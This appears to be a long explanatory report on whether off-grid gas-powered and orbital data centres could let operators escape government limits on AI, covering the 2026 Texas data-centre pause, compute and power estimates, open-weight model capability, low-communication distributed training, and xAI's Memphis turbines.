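# Off-grid and orbital AI computing: would it defeat limits on AI deployment?

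## What would it mean to limit AI, and which limits depend on the power grid?

An off-grid data centre generates its own electricity, for instance from gas turbines, and has no connection to the public grid. An orbital data centre is one or more satellites that carry AI chips and process work sent from Earth or from space. Developers have turned to off-grid power because a new grid connection can take years. Orbital computing barely exists yet. Forethought's feasibility study *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) mentions 12 working satellites in China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which has run an Alibaba language model in orbit, and far larger plans by Google and SpaceX. Neither kind of data centre would use the public electricity supply, which governments already know how to meter and cut off. How much that matters depends on what a government wants to limit and what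 it can withhold besides electricity.

### The pause in Texas

On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main power grid and said no project could move forward until the audit was complete. Requests to join that grid totalled more than 474 gigawatts, over five times its record peak demand, and about 90 percent of them were for data centres (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*).

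The pause did not cover many proposed data centres. According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026), ERCOT, the nonprofit that manages the grid, said it had authority only over grid connections for data centres that want at least 75 megawatts, enough for nearly 19,000 homes. More than 150 proposed sites of between 25 and 75 megawatts only had to fill in a survey. A data centre with its own power plant needed nothing from ERCOT, so the pause did not apply to it. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) gives the example of a gas plant that Chevron plans in West Texas solely to power a Microsoft data centre.

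Abbott asked about tax breaks, electricity, water, effects on neighbours and ownership, but not about how many chips a site would hold or which models it would run. ERCOT also applied the same pause to large cryptocurrency mines, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The pause limited electricity demand and happened to fall mostly on data centres.

Seven weeks later, on September 21, Abbott closed the gap through environmental permits. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air and water permits, to issue none for data centre projects until ERCOT had completed its review. The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026) linked the order to a concern that developers who generate their own power would escape the August pause. The order covered these developers too, since a power plant on a data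 centre's own land may need a TCEQ permit even if the site never connects to the grid. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) warned developers of off-grid, or "islanded", sites that they now faced the delay they may have expected to avoid.

Enforcement was patchy at first. The advocacy group Public Citizen listed at least six stormwater permits, approved after the order, that it tied to data centres. TCEQ then suspended them, as Foxhall (2026) reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. The agency also shut down its automated filing system so that staff would have to review each application, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

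The permit pause lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost his re-election on November 3, his office told TCEQ on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by November 16 TCEQ was issuing permits again. At least one appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at its Texas base, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The National Law Review reported no known ERCOT notice lifting the grid pause as of November 28, and ERCOT's full findings were not due until December 10. So at the end of November, a developer who wanted 75 megawatts from the grid apparently still had to wait, while one who brought their own turbines could get a permit. That may change again in January, when Gina Hinojosa becomes governor, because she promised during her campaign to keep approvals on hold until the legislature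 passes new laws.

### Compute, and the power it needs

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks, so a deployed model needs compute for as long as anyone uses it.

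A common unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia rates that chip at up to 700 watts, not counting the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's rating by 1.82 to account for processors, switches and storage, and then by a factor for cooling and other building loads (1.14 at specialised AI sites in 2023), for a total of about 1.45 kilowatts per H100. ERCOT estimates that a megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) supplies about 250 Texas homes at peak demand, so one H100 with its share of the equipment draws a bit more than a third as much as a home does at that hour. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, and Epoch assumes in its projections that computing per watt will rise about 26 percent a year.

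On these figures, the 75-megawatt line in Texas corresponds to roughly 50,000 H100s. The leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, so a site just under the line, which ERCOT calls "medium-sized" in 2026, could hold half that much computing power with H100s and more with newer chips.

The largest data centres have since reached a gigawatt, or a million kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

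Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power, which is close to the peak demand of New York State. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a much lower figure, over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents. Most of the difference is probably due to supporting equipment, since the 30-gigawatt estimate includes a multiplier of 2.5 to account for it. Without that multiplier, the estimate is 12 gigawatts.

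### Four things a government might limit

"Limiting AI" can mean quite different policies, and the grid helps with some of them far more than with others.

A government might cap new training runs. A large run uses a great many chips for one job. If the trends Epoch AI observed continue, the largest run two years ahead could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.4 million it expected at the most powerful single site of 2026. If such a run draws on the grid, the grid operator will almost certainly know that the site exists, though not what the chips are doing. A cap on training would also still allow people to use every existing model.

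A different policy would cap total deployment by restricting the compute available for inference across the whole economy, so a chip in a small site would count as much as a chip in a large one. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have about 20.4 gigawatts of capacity, including cooling, compared with 30 gigawatts for all AI chips sold through 2025. Perhaps a third of the world's AI compute is therefore outside those data centres, and probably more, since sales continued in 2026. Electricity use is a tolerable proxy for the amount of computing, so metering power would help a government enforce such a cap.

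Withdrawing a particular model, say because it has turned out to be dangerous, hardly involves the grid. The same chips can serve many models, and a utility can't tell from the meter which one is running, so it could enforce the withdrawal only by cutting power to everything at the site. The order has to go to whoever holds the weights. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, that could be thousands of people.

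Finally, a government might stop the building of data centres, a policy Texas tried in part. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, calls the state's August order narrower than New York's statewide moratorium. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that the New York moratorium began in July 2026 and runs for a year. A building freeze slows growth but doesn't affect data centres already running. The grid is also more useful for this limit than for any other, because connections are scarce and developers have to ask for them.

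Self-generation therefore weakens a government's control most when it wants to slow construction, and hardly at all when it wants to withdraw a particular model. Forethought expects limited bandwidth between satellites to confine early orbital data centres to inference, so they would affect a cap on deployment, or the withdrawal of a model, well before they affected a cap on training.

### Six levers

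A lever here is something a government can withhold or act on to enforce any of these limits. Electricity is one of six.

| Lever | If the data centre leaves the grid | If it leaves the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Intact | Intact before launch; afterwards it affects only replacements |
| Power | Weakened: no grid switch, but fuel and turbines remain | Removed |
| Sites and permits | Intact | Weakened: launch and radio licences replace land permits |
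| Network links | Intact | Weakened: the links run through ground stations in several countries |
| Operators | Intact | Intact for the operator's home state, weak for most others |
| Physical force | Intact, once the authorities know the site | Greatly weakened |

Restricting the supply of chips could limit AI because so few companies make them. Epoch AI counts sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and doesn't think that smaller makers would change its totals meaningfully. But the restriction would work slowly, since chips already installed keep running. It would become somewhat more effective over time in orbit, where nobody can replace a failed chip. Forethought assumes that a satellite fleet loses about 9 percent of its compute each year and that the hardware lasts five years. At that rate, about 62 percent would remain at the end of the fifth year, so a fleet without new chips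 would shrink for several years before it stopped working.

Cutting off grid power is fast by comparison and doesn't require anyone inside the data centre to cooperate, although backup generators can keep a site running for a while. A site that runs on its own gas turbines can't be shut down this way, but it still needs a fuel supply, and its owner had to buy the turbines from manufacturers with multi-year backlogs. Solar panels and batteries on land would remove the need for fuel. A satellite in the right orbit gets near-continuous sunlight, which no supplier can withhold.

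Texas has already tested using permits to limit off-grid sites, and for eight weeks this mostly worked. A self-powered site may need more permits than one on the grid, because it is also a power plant. The weakness is timing, since the September order affected only projects that did not yet have their permits. In orbit, a national regulator replaces the county, the state environmental agency and the utility, as with the US licence of November 2026 for up to one million SpaceX computing satellites. A Texas governor therefore could not use permits to limit orbital computing, though doing so is arguably simpler for the federal government.

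A data centre that generates its own power still needs a network link to sell inference to customers, and a government can order the network company to cut that link. Cutting the link works less well against training, which needs no customers while it runs. Satellites depend on a ground segment, meaning the control centres, ground stations and network links through which people command and use them. A state can close the stations on its own territory but has no direct control over stations elsewhere.

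Governments can limit AI through the company that operates it, including its staff, bank accounts and contracts, and a change of power source alters none of these. Moving computing to orbit may even leave fewer operators to regulate. Forethought regards SpaceX's Starship rocket as the only near-term route to large-scale orbital computing, and SpaceX has also run a frontier AI laboratory since it acquired xAI. The US government could therefore focus on one company, while other countries would depend on that company and on the US government.

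Physical force is the last resort for enforcing a limit on AI. Police can enter a remote gas-powered site much as they would one in a city, if they know where it is. But nobody can realistically send officers to board thousands of satellites, and the few states able to destroy a satellite would endanger other spacecraft with the debris.

### Out of reach, or only out of sight?

Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, argues in a JURIST opinion piece, *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), that orbit offers a real escape from limits on AI. He writes that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected." He imagines a data breach on a SpaceX server 500 kilometres up. The United States has jurisdiction over the satellite under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, while Indian or European privacy law still covers the data of Indian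 or European users. But a court on the ground can't seize the server, and in Sharma's reading no treaty obliges the United States to enforce another country's privacy law. He wants international law to require monitoring software inside the hardware, because inspectors can't reach it.

The opposing claim is that when computers move to orbit, the rest of the business stays on Earth. Their owner still has offices and bank accounts there, a handful of companies make the chips, and the customers live in countries whose courts can fine them or forbid them to buy. Satellites also need commands from the ground and have to be replaced every few years. If that's right, governments could enforce limits mainly through the operator, and it would hardly matter that the hardware is in orbit.

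Sharma concedes part of this when he accepts that the United States keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the hardware. His example works well for a regulator in another country, but much less well for the US government, which could order an American company to stop. His claim that the hardware can't be "sanctioned" looks like the weakest of the three, since sanctions act on payments, suppliers and customers, all of which stay on the ground. His claim that it can't be "inspected" is the strongest, because even the US government couldn't send someone up to count chips, although it could count them before launch.

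The claim that everything important stays on Earth also has a weakness, because it depends on people obeying or a court compelling them in time. A government facing a defiant operator can cut the power to a grid-connected data centre, and it can stop the gas supply or send police to an off-grid one on land. It can do none of these things to a satellite, which keeps running on solar power during the legal dispute. If the operator and its home state both cooperate, orbit adds little difficulty, so the two claims differ mainly over what happens when either the operator or the state refuses.

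## How much computing does a capable model need, and must it sit in one place?

An off-grid site or a satellite that keeps running against a government's wishes matters only as much as the models it can run. Running a capable model takes fairly little compute. One server with eight chips can hold an open-weight model that scores close to the best closed models of mid-2025. Training a new model takes far more compute, and until recently it also required the chips to be close together. Several groups have now trained models across sites linked only by ordinary internet connections, although those runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones.

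### What one server, a small site and a large site can run

Memory determines which models a server can hold. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB. The server draws about 10 kilowatts, or nearly 12 with cooling. Developers often store each parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model's weights) in 2 bytes, and operators can round it to 1 byte or half a byte with some loss of quality. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, has 235 billion parameters, which take up 470 GB at 2 bytes each and leave room on the server for the conversations in progress. At half a byte per parameter, the same server could hold a model of roughly a trillion parameters.

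Bigger models need a few servers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, among the most of any open-weight model. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 1,400 GB, so three H100 servers could hold them. Those servers would draw about 35 kilowatts with cooling, roughly what nine Texas homes use at peak demand. Nvidia's newer GB200 racks link 72 chips with over 13,000 GB of memory in total, enough to hold Kimi K3 at the full 2 bytes per parameter. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, such a rack needs about 200 kilowatts of site power, so a 1-megawatt site could power five.

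Output is harder to determine, and these figures are estimates from chip specifications, not measurements. Models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters in English. Each token takes roughly two calculations for every parameter the model uses. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, so each token takes about 44 billion calculations. At their peak, eight H100s can do about 8 quadrillion calculations a second, enough for 180,000 tokens. In practice, the chips spend most of their time during inference fetching weights and earlier text from memory. If they reach 5 percent of their peak, the server produces about 9,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 300 simultaneous replies at 30 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people read. Actual output could be several times higher in a well-tuned service, or several times lower with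 long documents.

If a typical user receives 10,000 tokens a day, the server can serve about 40,000 people while busy half the time. But an AI agent working nonstop at 30 tokens a second uses 2.6 million tokens a day, so the same server could support only 300 such agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shift from chat to agents would help explain this, but so would an increase in users.

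The table extends the estimates to larger sites, still with H100s running Qwen3-235B. A model that uses twice as many parameters per token would produce about half as much text.

| Site | Largest open-weight model it can hold | Tokens a second | Daily chat users | Time to repeat Kimi K2.5's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, about 10 kW (8 H100s) | About 1 trillion parameters, at half a byte each | 9,000 | 40,000 | 77 years |
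| 1 MW (690 H100s) | Kimi K3, in many copies | 800,000 | 3 million | 11 months |
| 10 MW (6,900 H100s) | The same | 8 million | 30 million | 1 month |
| 100 MW (69,000 H100s) | The same | 80 million | 300 million | 3 days |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The column also assumes that the chips run at 30 percent of their peak, and it leaves out experiments and failed runs, so a real project would take longer. Even without those, a single server that can run a good model would need a human lifetime to train one.

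A 100-megawatt site can run the same open-weight models as a 1-megawatt site, but it can also serve far more people and train its own models. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, such a site could repeat that training run in about five weeks. The largest sites are now ten times as big. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, one of them, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

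The mid-sized sites in the table pose the most difficulty for a cap on deployment. On these estimates, a 10-megawatt site could provide enough computing to answer everyday questions for a medium-sized country, yet it is well below the 25-megawatt minimum for ERCOT's survey in Texas.

### How good are the models that anyone can download?

A small site that can't train its own model has to use one that others publish. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap may have widened a little.

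Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, is a fair example. It scores 151.6, between GPT-5.1 from November 2025 (149.7) and GPT-5.2 from December (153.7). GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scores 158.2. These scores are quite uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159. Qwen3-235B, the model that fits on one server at full precision, scores 145.8, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 and 126 for the original GPT-4.

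The lag is longer for some skills. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models trail by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). Public benchmarks may also understate the lag of open models in general. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and concludes that the true gap is almost twice what public tests show. If that applied to the ECI, the true lag would be closer to eight months. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run degraded versions.

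Whether downloadable models lag closed ones by four months or eight, a small site can run a model nearly as capable as the best closed models were at some point in the past year. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models profitable. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. So small sites have probably become more useful mainly because downloadable models got better.

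This depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through the company's service, although Alibaba had published the weights of earlier models. If other companies also withheld their weights, small sites would keep the models they had but fall further behind each month.

### Why inference splits up and ordinary training doesn't

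Requests to a model are independent of one another. A server answering a question for someone in Lagos doesn't have to communicate with a server writing code for someone in Lima, as long as each has its own copy of the weights. A company could therefore run a hundred small sites instead of one large one and offer much the same service, though somewhat less efficiently, because small sites can't absorb peaks in demand as well.

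Text needs little bandwidth. A token is about 4 bytes, so a server that produces 9,000 tokens a second sends about 0.3 megabits a second. Even if its users sent ten times as much text as they got back, a home internet connection could carry the traffic. By the same arithmetic, a 100-megawatt site would send about 2.5 gigabits a second. Images and video would need much more.

This only works between copies of a model. The chips that share one copy have to exchange results for every token, which is quick inside a server and slow across a country. Toth and Oprisa (2026) explain in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that when an ordinary language model is split across distant hosts, each token has to pass through all of them before the next one can start. Their method, developed at the company Spheroid Labs, refines a whole passage in one trip through the hosts. They used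 it to serve a model with the dimensions of a 75.8-billion-parameter one across three hosts on the public internet. They tested only the serving system at that size, and the model they trained was small.

Ordinary training is different because every step depends on the one before. Developers split each batch of text among many copies of the model. Each copy computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter for how much that parameter should change. The copies then average their gradients and adjust their parameters. No copy can start the next batch until the average arrives, so one slow chip delays all the others. The gradient each copy sends is also as large as the model.

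Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes about 235,000 updates. Each update would take about eight days to exchange, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years. The outside connections of a single GB200 rack carry 28.8 terabits a second, nearly half a million times as much as a home connection.

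Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference to check that chips aren't taking part in a banned training run. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but an outside connection that is fast enough for text and too slow for gradients. How well that would work depends on how much developers can shrink the messages that training needs.

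### Training with less communication

Low-communication training has distant sites exchange updates rarely and in compressed form. Most versions build on DiLoCo, a method published in 2023 by researchers at Google DeepMind. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of local steps, without contacting the others.
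3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is its update.
4. The sites compress their updates and exchange them.
5. They average the updates and apply the result to the starting weights, which gives everyone the same weights for the next round.

If there are $M$ sites, $\theta$ is the set of starting weights and $\theta_m$ is what site $m$ has after its local steps, then the new weights are

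$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far to move. Take a single weight that starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at another. The updates are 0.10 and 0.04, their average is 0.07, and with $\alpha = 1$ the new weight is 0.93, halfway between the two. DiLoCo goes beyond plain averaging by also carrying over some of the movement from earlier rounds. This makes the model much better, according to Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

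The local steps save the most communication. With 500 per round, the sites communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training, and Epoch AI reports that performance fell only slightly at that setting in the original DiLoCo experiments. A later version also sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once.

Compression reduces the amount of data sites still have to send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that combined it with 30 local steps. The method divides each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each value sent takes 14 bits, 2 for the rounded value and 12 for its position in the block. The site stores most of what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's update, so small changes that keep going in the same direction add up and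 are eventually sent.

At 2 bytes each, the parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model come to 144 GB, which would take over three hours to send at 100 megabits a second. Lidin and colleagues measure their compression against 4-byte precision, at which an update is 288 GB and takes 6.4 hours to send. Their method shrinks the update about 146 times, to just under 2 GB, which takes about 160 seconds to send. Since the sites in this run trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, a delay of 160 seconds is tolerable but one of several hours is not.

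Training traffic is still heavier than inference traffic. A 2 GB update every 20 minutes averages about 13 megabits a second, roughly 40 times what an eight-chip server needs to send its text. The gap between the two, which Scher and Thiergart's proposal relies on, is therefore much smaller than with ordinary training, but it remains.

### What the published runs achieved

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in 2024 at up to 14 sites with eight H100 chips each. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 82 percent of the time. The model was weak. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it got 32.7 percent on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, while Meta's smaller Llama 2 7B got 41.7 percent. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that another group trained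 over the internet, got 24.2 percent, about what guessing would give.

Covenant-72B did much better. Up to 20 sites, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly ahead of the 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text, but it scored lower than Llama 2 on some other tests. This is good evidence that training across many sites works at 72 billion parameters, but because Llama 2 dates from 2023, it is not good evidence that the method can match the best models of 2026.

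Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average and that the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the link speeds they assume, which are at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Each site needs a 2 GB update from each of the 19 others, and downloading them all at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. The chips would then be computing about two-thirds of the time. Perhaps many participants had faster connections. Even at the assumed speeds, the run would have been practical, though slower.

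Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites train a model together without waiting for one another. A small central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for more, and then proceeds without the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

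In simulations with eight data centres, this method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. When divided into eight independent groups, the chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that can carry on without its failed chips. Google has a reason to want this, since its own clusters are growing and failures become routine at that size. The researchers compared model quality at up to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

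### A few large sites or many small ones

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues for distinguishing two terms that people often use interchangeably. In its terms, training is distributed when one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, and decentralised when many contributors pool their chips with nobody in charge. The algorithms overlap, but the two would pose very different problems for a government.

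Large companies already train models across several data centres, and Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The run would use about 100 times as much compute as the largest training run known at the time, which was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4.

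Training across these sites wouldn't need low-communication methods. The sites would finish a batch about every 5 seconds and then have a quarter of a second to average their gradients, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. Light in a fibre crosses the 4,800-kilometre network in 24 milliseconds, so distance isn't an obstacle. The links would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

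So a developer that can't get 10 gigawatts in one place could get it across 23 sites, and the design doesn't require the power to come from the public grid. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large campuses where they can get them, because extra sites mean more permits, more points of failure and harder engineering. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that even when a run is split up this way, each data centre would be too big to keep secret, and the fibre between them would be a large construction project too.

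Many small sites would be harder for a government to deal with, but they are much worse at training. Copies of the model diverge during the local steps, and their average is worse than what a single cluster would have learned. Epoch AI estimates that splitting training across eight sites instead of one has the same effect as using 1.5 times less compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one to reach the same quality. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no clear penalty with eight groups of chips, but they compared benchmark scores, which are noisy enough to hide the effect of using 1.5 times less compute.

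Slow or unreliable sites cause further losses. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues mixed two generations of chips and moved on as soon as one group had reported, the average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 percent. Waiting briefly for the others restored it to 37.0. In Toth and Oprisa's simulations, quality dropped sharply once fewer than about 60 percent of updates arrived in time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's exchanges as "brittle to stragglers and transient failures" and proposes letting sites agree only approximately.

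Memory is another limit. If every site holds the whole model, the model must fit in the memory of the smallest site. *Orion-100B*, by the rival developer Macrocosmos, says that anyone was allowed to join Covenant-72B but almost nobody had the eight B200 chips required. The alternative is to split the model among the participants. Pluralis reports training a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way over the internet, on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips. That is about ten times as many chips as Covenant-72B used, for a model about a tenth of the size.

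Covenant-72B's training also relied on central points. A validator scored the updates and chose which to use, and the sites exchanged the updates through storage at one company, Cloudflare. An order to Cloudflare could presumably have interrupted the run, at least until the participants found another host. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, though several developers were aiming for it.

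The biggest obstacle for small contributors is the number of chips. At the end of 2025, the largest active network that Epoch AI could find had about a 300th of the computing power of a frontier data centre. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. It also cites Folding@home, a network of computers lent by volunteers for protein research, which at its peak could in theory have done about as many calculations in 100 days as went into training GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that such totals don't carry over directly to AI, which is a different kind of workload. They also expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be without reducing how many a developer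 needs.

Small sites have better prospects in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights in favour of the best attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, so sites can do it independently and need updated weights only occasionally. To train INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect started from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and used over 800 machines to generate attempts. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though it's unclear whether the dispersed training caused this. Still, the approach suits anyone who has a modest number of chips and a good open-weight model to start from.

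*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that distributed training can undercut rules that governments might base only on the size of a cluster, such as a requirement to register clusters above a certain size.

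## Can a data centre run without the grid, on land or at sea?

Developers can already run a large data centre without the public grid, and most who plan to do so will burn natural gas on site. Solar panels and batteries could replace most or all of the gas, but they would cost more up front and need far more land. Most underwater data centres so far have drawn their electricity from shore, so a data centre at sea is not necessarily independent of power from land.

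### Off the grid, or only behind the meter?

People often call a site "off-grid" when it has a grid connection. COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from the University of Texas at Austin, distinguishes isolated systems from "behind the meter" generation, which a customer owns and runs on its own side of the utility's meter. According to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*, the research firm Cleanview found 46 US projects to build private power plants for data centres that also connect to the grid. These projects made up 30 percent of all planned data centre capacity in the country, and 90 percent of them were announced in 2025. A later Cleanview count, cited in Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*, puts the total at 59 data centres and 90 gigawatts, about half of it in Texas.

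Chevron's gas plant for Microsoft in West Texas would supply 2.67 gigawatts from 2028 under a 20-year contract, with no connection to the Texas grid, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*.

A data centre that can generate all the electricity it needs will keep running even if a government has the utility disconnect it. Many operators still want a grid connection. Peter Perri, a data centre investor quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers*, describes on-site generation as a bridge that companies use until the grid can supply them.

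### Gas turbines and engines

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator, much as a jet engine spins a fan. A gas engine does the same with pistons. Engines are usually smaller, so a site needs more of them but can add them a few at a time. A large site needs a gas pipeline for either type.

Gas power is popular because it is fast to install and takes up little room. Perri estimates that a 1-gigawatt gas plant fits on about 40 acres, while a solar farm with the same rating needs about 5,000. Turbines are also cheap compared with the computing hardware they power. Forethought uses a price of $562 per kilowatt, or $56 million for 100 megawatts, while the hardware for a site that size would cost about $2.6 billion.

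An off-grid data centre would need spare turbines, however. Perri says a single power plant is about 90 percent reliable, while data centre operators want 99.999 percent. Trailer-mounted turbines like those xAI uses near Memphis average about 18 megawatts each, so six could supply a 100-megawatt site. If each were available 90 percent of the time and they failed independently, all six would run together only 53 percent of the time. To have at least six running 99.999 percent of the time, an operator would need 13 turbines, or 11 for 99.9 percent. Thirteen would cost only about $134 million, so a company that can get turbines can afford the spares.

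An AI developer may not need such high reliability. A training run can restart from a saved copy of the weights after an interruption, and a company serving a model can slow down or turn away some requests when a turbine fails.

Turbines are harder to get than to pay for. The wait for some large models is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. SpaceX has started making its own turbine blades to get generators sooner, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports. Companies can also avoid the wait by using smaller turbines on trailers, which have led to the biggest legal fight so far over self-powered computing.

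### xAI's turbines near Memphis

xAI, which SpaceX now owns and calls SpaceXAI, brought its first Memphis data centre online in 122 days. It ran as many as 35 gas turbines there that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*.

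xAI then did much the same thing on a larger scale with its second data centre, Colossus 2. The data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its turbines stand about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI in 2025 that it needed no air permits because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile". They sit on trailers and can run for up to 12 months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

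The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI installed the turbines between August 1 and December 18, 2025, and that by April at least 27 were on site, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. If that's right, xAI took less than five months to install enough turbines to supply nearly half the power that the computing equipment at New Carlisle, one of the world's largest data centres, can use.

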